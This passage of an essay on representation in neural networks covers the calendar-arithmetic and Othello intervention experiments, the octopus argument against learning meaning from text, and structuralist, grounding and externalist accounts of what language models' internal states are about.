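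### A calendar calculation without the calendar circle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, expected that a large language model might use one of these methods for the calendar. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models that Engels and colleagues tested. It also arranges months in a circle. But to work out which month comes six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then turns 14 into February, rather than adding on the circle.

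To find where the calculation happens, they searched for a small set of directions that carries the month mentioned in the question. They then copied the part of the state in those directions from one prompt to another. If they copy it from "six months after October" to "two months after April", the model should answer "December", two months after October. Just before the feedforward part of layer 18, copying the starting month worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, that success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while copying the answer itself worked almost perfectly. The model therefore combines the month and the number in that part of layer 18. However, at the point in the text where this happens, a circle for the answer can't be found reliably until layers 22 to 25.

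Copying states between calendar questions and ordinary sums gave the clearest evidence:

- When they copied the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, such exchanges produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time. For months, this was about as often as the model normally answers correctly.
- When they copied the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer "14". Exchanges of this kind gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. They never made the model answer with a month.
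- Sums that end on the same month stayed distinct. A question whose sum was 3 and one whose sum was 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers.

The model's errors also fit this account. Most occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as with two months after December. Moving around a circle should be no harder there than anywhere else. But Llama 3 8B made only one error on 144 questions about months, so this pattern doesn't show that every related model works the same way.

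The model represents the sum itself as positions on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. The numbers 4 and 14 share a position on the circle with period 10, four tenths of the way round, but are on opposite sides of the circle with period 20. Feucht and colleagues found these circles using ordinary sums, then changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours by changing positions on them. They had to make the changes ten times stronger than the original signal, which suggests that the circles they altered don't fully control the answer.

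The researchers traced most of the addition to 28 units in the feedforward part of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the units in that part. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other units there reduced it only to 86 per cent.

This is consistent with the earlier experiments on circles. Changing a month's position on its circle can change the answer because the position indicates which month the question mentioned, even if the model then does the arithmetic in ordinary numbers. So a circle's effect on the output doesn't prove that the model uses the circle's resemblance to the calendar. The structure used for the addition resembles the calendar less closely, since it represents 3 and 15 differently even though both correspond to March.

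The model might still use the calendar circle for something else. Feucht and colleagues didn't examine how the model turns 14 back into February, which could involve the circle. They also didn't test questions about earlier months or about how far apart two months are.

### A board inside an Othello network

In experiments with the board game Othello, researchers change part of a larger structure inside a network. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board.

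In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was a list of moves such as C5 and D6, with no board or rules. After training, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It hadn't simply memorised games, because a model trained without any games that began with C5 had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

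The researchers then trained probes to recover the board from the model's internal states. Probes that could only add up weighted activations got at least 20 per cent of tiles wrong, but more flexible probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. The flexible probes, rather than the model, may therefore have computed the board, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises.

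To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the model's internal states until the probe's reading of one tile changed, for example from white to black. They then took as many of the model's top choices as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted every illegal choice and every legal move missing from those choices. Each illegal choice counted as two errors because it took the place of a legal move.

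| Boards tested | Errors without the change | Errors after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that could occur in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 that could not | 2.59 | 0.06 |

An average of 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 boards. The result for impossible boards is especially impressive because no game in the training data could have led to them.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely answered the worry about the probe. Nanda and colleagues found that the model encodes tiles as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these categories, a simple linear probe was up to 99.6 per cent accurate. Adding a single vector for a tile at each layer changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier method, with an average of 0.10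 errors.

Interventions also narrow down what the states could represent. The same vector makes a tile count as black on one turn and white on the next, so "belongs to the current player" describes its effect better than "is black". Interventions can distinguish between two descriptions of a state's content when the descriptions imply different effects.

From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues found the correct moves increasingly often in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler methods may be enough once few tiles are empty. The model therefore doesn't always update the board first and then find the legal moves, which is how *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account. Yet altering the model's internal board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with only 0.11 errors on average. So a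 structure can affect the output even where the model may have another way to find the answer.

The experiments alter several layers because changing only one is less effective. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a tile in the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. When they repeated the change in later layers, the model stopped correcting it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the board to something on scratch paper, which several layers gradually fill in while also using it. The next layer's correction is not necessarily the error detection that Mamak and Miłkowski require of a representational system, because that layer also has access to the list of moves and might write the tile's state again without comparing it with anything.

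It's less clear that these experiments support structuralism. They changed who owned a tile, not how the model's states for different tiles are related. A detector theory can explain the results by saying that the model has a separate detector for each tile and later layers combine the detectors according to the rules. When Li and colleagues plotted the directions their probes used for different tiles, neighbouring tiles formed a pattern somewhat like the board's grid. Even probes of an untrained model gave a jumbled version of it. Testing whether that pattern matters would require rearranging the directions and seeing whether the model then made mistakes about which tiles lie in a line.

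A structuralist might answer that the important relations are in the weights, which have to treat tiles in the same row or diagonal as connected. That seems plausible, since the model couldn't reliably find legal moves otherwise. The resemblance would then be between the board and how the model processes its states, and the distances between the states might not matter.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello learned very similar board features. This makes it less likely that these features are peculiar to one model, but it doesn't show that the other models use them in the same way.

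### When several domains match

Williams proposes an experiment for cases where a network's states match two domains. Experimenters adjust the states to match one domain better while keeping their match with the other constant, then do the reverse, and compare the effects on performance. For example, a colour network's states might match both the hue circle and the distances between reflectance spectra. If the network's judgements of which chips look alike improved only when its states matched hue more closely, that would be evidence that it exploits that match.

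Williams accepts that different standards of success could lead to different conclusions about which match a system exploits, and uses the system's training to decide between them. Chen and colleagues altered only the match with real locations, so their experiment couldn't show whether some other structure, such as patterns in how people write about cities, better explained the models' success.

The method also requires that the domains differ in structure, which they sometimes don't. An Othello board can be turned by half a turn, or reflected across either long diagonal, without changing the rules or the starting position. Including the original labelling, this gives four ways to label the tiles that preserve every legal game. For instance, the half turn changes the opening move C5 to F4, and one of the reflections changes it to E3. As with the pentagon of hues, no change to the internal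 structure could favour one labelling over another. We know which states concern C5 only from how they respond when C5 appears in the list of moves.

Even after we settle the labels, it isn't obvious that the states are about discs on a board. A computer generated the training games, so no physical discs were involved. One could say that the model represents an imaginary board, or facts about which moves can follow which. Every change to the internal board changes both in the same way, so these experiments can't distinguish between the two interpretations.

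In Llama-3.1-8B, a state for 14 can lead to "February" in a question about months, to 14:00 in one about hours, and to "14" in an ordinary sum. A structuralist could say that the state represents the number 14 in all three cases. Or its content might depend on which process uses it, in keeping with Mamak and Miłkowski's view that one vehicle can take part in several correspondences. The results of swapping states between prompts fit both descriptions, because the tasks differ in the model's input and output, not in the structure that does the adding.

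## What language models trained only on text could represent

Merullo and colleagues altered the internal states of a language model that had only ever received and produced text, and its answer changed to "Beijing". Theories of content differ on whether the altered states are about a city or only about the word "Beijing" and the words that tend to appear near it.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, where form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They take meaning to be a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they think it gives a system too little information to learn the relation.

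In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" appears in similar contexts to "mango", but it couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects. It falls back on something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here.

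When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models often give plausible answers to such questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore change the story so that A might never notice the switch. This drops Bender and Koller's prediction but keeps the question of whether the octopus's messages, or the states that produce them, are about coconuts at all.

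*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds Bender and Koller's argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not all. Their argument is about understanding, which may require more than representation. But Williams thinks their octopus thought experiment raises a similar problem for representation, because it is hard to see how a system that deals only with text could represent anything but text.

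### Matching words to the world

Williams explains that the octopus argument is most convincing if only causes and correlations can connect an internal state with the world. Structural resemblance offers another connection. Anders Søgaard, a researcher in language processing, replied to Bender and Koller in 2023 that the way people use words reflects the world they live in, so the arrangement of words in a model's activation space should come to resemble the arrangement of the things they name. If the two arrangements fit together in only one way, the fit will show what each word refers to.

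Søgaard imagines a radio that has a one-pixel camera and learns from talk programmes which contexts each colour word occurs in. If the words have the same arrangement as the colours the camera registers, the radio can match each word to its colour without any labelled samples. As with the pentagon of hues, the method fails if the colours are spaced too evenly.

He also compared a language model with an image classifier. He used a few known pairs of images and words to fit a linear map from one activation space to the other, then tested the map on new images. In 68 per cent of cases, the right word was among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059 candidates. Chance would give about 0.1 per cent. The two arrangements are clearly related, but the experiment doesn't test the radio's method because it began with known pairs. Jha and colleagues translated between models without such pairs, but both of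 their models were text models.

The camera matters more than Søgaard's argument suggests, because colours affect the radio through it and coconuts don't affect the octopus in this way. Someone who had both the octopus's word patterns and a catalogue of the island could perhaps match the two, which would count against Bender and Koller's claim that text contains too little information. But the octopus has no catalogue, so someone else's ability to do the matching doesn't show that the octopus's own states are about coconuts. A strong structuralist can say that the match fixes content whether or not anyone discovers it, but would then have to explain why the states aren't also about everything else that matches.

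### When Poland moves its capital

Williams's warning that one match may be a by-product of another applies here. Words for similar colours tend to occur in similar contexts, so the statistics of language partly match the colours. If a model's states match those statistics because this helps it predict text, they will also match the colours to some degree, even if the match with the colours doesn't affect its predictions. The study of colour words fits this explanation, since the simpler fastText matched the colours almost as well as BERT.

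To find out which match a model exploits, we need to know what counts as success for it, and Williams shows why this is difficult. If Poland officially moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, few people would hear the news at first, and most would still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model trained before the move would also answer "Warsaw".

| Answer after the move | If the task is to name the capital | If the task is to predict what people write |
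|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Fails | Succeeds |
| Kraków | Succeeds | Fails |

When a language model answers a question about capitals, we can describe its task as naming capitals or as predicting text. If the task is naming capitals, success depends on a match between the model's internal states and political geography, but if it is predicting text, a match with people's habits of writing is enough. The model's internal states, inputs and outputs are the same under both descriptions, so we can't choose between them by examining its structure or behaviour.

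### What training rewards

Williams looks for the answer in training, following Shea's view that the history of a behaviour determines what counts as success. Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. The training program compares the prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable, whether the sentence is true or false.

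Training favours predictions that match the text, even when most of the text is wrong. Programs commonly score a prediction as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, so lower scores are better. Suppose developers train a new model on text from just after the move, in which 90 per cent of the relevant sentences say "Warsaw" and 10 per cent say "Kraków". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.33 on average. A model that has learned the truth, and gives "Kraków" 0.9 and "Warsaw" 0.1, scores 2.08 on average, so training would push its probabilities towards those of the first model.

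Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters say which of two answers they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and its scores guide the language model's training. Developers may ask the raters to judge how helpful, honest and harmless the answers are. Williams argues that an answer's truth now helps explain why training strengthened the model's tendency to give it, so the model can acquire the task of answering truthfully.

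A model trained only on prediction could still represent more than words because, as Williams points out, representing the facts might be a useful step towards predicting text. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, for example, a model might start from the real capitals and then introduce likely mistakes. But it might also go straight from "Poland" to "Warsaw" because of how the words occur together. The model's overall task doesn't settle which it does.

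Williams's proposed experiment, which varies a model's match with one structure at a time, could separate these possibilities if geography and the statistics of language differ enough, and he suggests that they do. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", the capital. Williams would judge a model trained only on prediction by how probable the resulting answers are as text, and a model trained on human feedback by whether the answers are true. By this standard, Chen and colleagues used the wrong measure when they moved cities on an internal map, because they scored the answers by whether they were correct even though neither of their models had been trained on human feedback.

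The experiment also needs to restrict what counts as the statistics of language. Simple counts of which words occur together are a real alternative to geography. The probability of each next word given everything before it is also a statistic of language, but models are trained to match it. If it were the alternative, bringing the model closer to it would always improve prediction, and the result could never favor geography.

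Williams concludes that a structural correspondence between a language model and the real world isn't enough for the model to represent the world, because the model must also exploit the correspondence. Dealing only with text doesn't prevent a model from doing so in principle. Whether any model does, and for which real-world structures, is a question for further experiments. These have to identify the internal structures that affect processing, then compare how much different correspondences contribute to the model's success, judged by a standard that fits its training.

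### Do raters reward the truth?

The strongest objection to Williams's contrast between the two kinds of training is that raters can be wrong too. If they haven't heard about Kraków, they will prefer the answer "Warsaw", and training will strengthen it. Human feedback would then select for answers that raters believe, just as prediction selects for words that people write.

Williams could answer that the raters' approval usually depends on the truth. Like the frog, which snaps at specks that are usually food, the model may have kept its habits because most of the answers raters approve are true. But one could defend prediction in a similar way. Before the move, people wrote "Warsaw" because Warsaw was the capital. The fact shaped their beliefs, their beliefs shaped the text, and the text shaped the model's weights. With human feedback, the fact reaches the weights through a rater's beliefs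 instead of a writer's.

Human feedback still differs from next-word prediction. A novel or a conspiracy theory is as good a source of next words as an encyclopaedia, whereas a rater who follows instructions to reward honesty will mark down any falsehood they spot. If raters look up the answers, the truth influences training much more. The difference therefore depends on how the raters work, so knowing only that a model was "trained on human feedback" doesn't tell us what it represents.

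A second difficulty is that Williams's account allows what a model represents to change while the relevant internal structure stays the same. Suppose human feedback makes a model more polite and more truthful but leaves its internal arrangement of countries and capitals unchanged. The arrangement could then come to represent political geography, when it previously represented only patterns in text, because the standard of success has changed. A moderate structuralist can accept this, since structure was only ever part of the explanation, but the change in content would be due to the model's history.

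Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss the best-known objection to theories on which a state's content depends on its history. In Donald Davidson's "Swampman" story, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a human being, with no past. Random weights could likewise happen to match those of a trained language model. The accidental model would answer every question as the trained one does, but its states would have no history to give them content. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but holds that he can acquire them by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. The accidental model would need further training to do the same, because answering questions doesn't change its weights. Strong structuralists avoid the objection because they hold that identical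 arrangements have identical content.

### Grounding without resemblance

Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that structural correspondence is enough, but they don't base their own account on it. They ask what could ground a model's vectors, that is, connect them to things in the world independently of how people interpret them. They distinguish five relations that researchers have called "grounding". The octopus clearly has relational grounding, because it has learned how words relate to one another, but it seems to lack referential grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing it represents.

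Coelho Mollo and Millière object to the common view that sensory experience would connect words to what they represent. They argue that linking the word "coconut" to a stored image of a coconut only links one representation to another, and doesn't explain what connects the image to coconuts. One could reply that the image resembles coconuts, but the explanation would then depend on resemblance, which would need its own defence.

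*The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version, 2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. A system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational links to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. The paper argues that language models can meet both without images or a body.

In a blog post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how text can provide the causal links. People write about what they see, do and learn from others, so the world affects what they write. Williams doubts that the links are strong enough, because people often talk about things that are absent, past, future or imaginary. A mention of a coconut is poor evidence that one is nearby. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people also depend on indirect links when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books. The comparison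 helps their case, although someone who reads about an ancient city has usually seen a modern one. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model's complete dependence on other people's reports is a substantial difference.

A long causal chain also has many links that a state might represent. Landau and Keren describe this problem for seeing a dog, where the brain's activity depends on the dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina. Jerry Fodor also asked why a state that a horse sometimes triggers in bad light represents dogs rather than dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light. For a text-only model, the chain from coconuts to an internal state runs through someone's experience, beliefs and sentences. The second condition is meant to pick out the right link. If training kept a state because information about coconuts made the model's answers accurate, the state is about coconuts.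 This again depends on the raters, who might have rewarded information about what people believe about coconuts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on human feedback and related kinds of fine-tuning, but they think prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their best examples are models trained on board games, such as the Othello network, where tracking the board helps predict the next move. They present this more tentatively, and board games are an easier case than ordinary language because every legal game follows the rules, while ordinary text includes errors, jokes and lies.

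Coelho Mollo and Millière's account can give content to states that a structural theory would leave out. Suppose a model has a separate state for each country's capital, and the distances between these states correspond to nothing. Training on accurate answers could still have selected each state because it carries information about one city. The states could then represent those cities on their account, but not on one based on resemblance, because the relations between the states don't match any relations between the cities.

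Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, objects that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour. If that is enough, representation seems very common. Coelho Mollo and Millière can largely accept this, since they don't claim that a system with grounded states has a mind or understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say a theory of content should explain, among other things, how a system can be in error and what will happen when someone alters its internal states. Content could help explain both even if the system understands nothing.

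### Words borrowed from speakers

Cappelen and Dever introduce their externalism in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) with SmartCredit, an imaginary credit-scoring network trained on millions of past cases scored by human assessors. When Lucie applies for a mortgage, SmartCredit outputs 550 and the bank turns her down. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever propose that SmartCredit's outputs get their content from its causal history, which includes the assessors' scores. The structure of the untrained program can't supply that content, because the same program could have learned to judge people's political affiliation from other training data.

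They draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that a name's reference passes from one speaker to another. Someone who overhears the name "Kraków" and thinks it is a river in Hungary can still use it to refer to the Polish city, because their use goes back to people who were talking about the city. Their beliefs about Kraków can be false without changing what the name refers to, so resemblance does little to determine reference.

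On an account like this, a language model could take over the reference of "Warsaw" from the people whose text it learned from. If Poland moved its capital, the model's sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" would then be false, even if the model had been trained only to predict text. This fits how people treat such answers, since someone who relied on the sentence would complain that it was wrong, even if it was a good prediction.

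Bender and Koller could object that the octopus does not intend to talk about coconuts, and that on Kripke's account speakers must intend to use a name as others do. Cappelen and Dever think existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human features, and they try to restate them to suit AI systems. Someone who thinks such intentions are essential to reference will think the restated theories are no longer about reference.

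The externalist account also applies more easily to a model's words than to its internal states. Lucie points to one unit in the middle of SmartCredit, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank tells her that it has no meaning by itself. People have used the word "Warsaw" for centuries, but nobody had used the activation pattern that precedes it in a particular model. An externalist can trace that pattern's causes and effects through training, but there are no earlier speakers from whom it could inherit a reference. Someone could therefore be an externalist about the model's sentences and a structuralist about some of its internal states.

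### Adding images and actions

The table applies each view to three kinds of model. Cappelen and Dever's entries extend their approach from SmartCredit to language models.

| View | Trained only to predict text | Also trained on human feedback | Also takes images or acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Cannot learn meaning | Their argument covers only training on prediction | Their argument doesn't apply if training links words with things |
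| Strong structuralism | Represents whatever its states match | No change unless the arrangement changes | No change unless the arrangement changes |
| Williams | May represent the world if matching it helps prediction | More reason to expect this, because success can include truth | Tasks can involve real things directly, but the model must still exploit the match |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Possible, most plausibly in limited domains such as board games | Yes, for states selected because their information makes answers accurate | Only if training selected the states for guiding success |
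| Cappelen and Dever | Words can take their reference from the people who wrote the text | The same, with further links to the raters | The same, with further links to things seen or handled |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model that learns to predict images might represent only patterns of pixels, just as a text model might represent only patterns of words. A language model also does not gain new contents merely by passing instructions to a robot that another program controls. Williams mentions a robot system called SayCan, which can break a request for help with a spilled drink into steps such as finding a sponge and wiping up. The whole system succeeds only if it deals with the spill. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this success gives content to the language model's states only if it helped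 to select those states.

They see a stronger case in recent models that learn from images, language and movement together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Training can keep some of these models' internal states because those states help choose actions that have the right effect on the world. The feedback can come directly from an object, such as a cup slipping out of a robot's grip, without depending on a rater's or writer's beliefs about it.

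A robot's internal states might have contents that don't correspond to human concepts, and Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the same is true of language models. For example, a state might track whether the robot's grip will hold, which depends on a mixture of weight, friction and shape that people have no word for. Researchers who compared the robot's states only with lists of familiar objects would find a poor match and might wrongly conclude that this state represented nothing.
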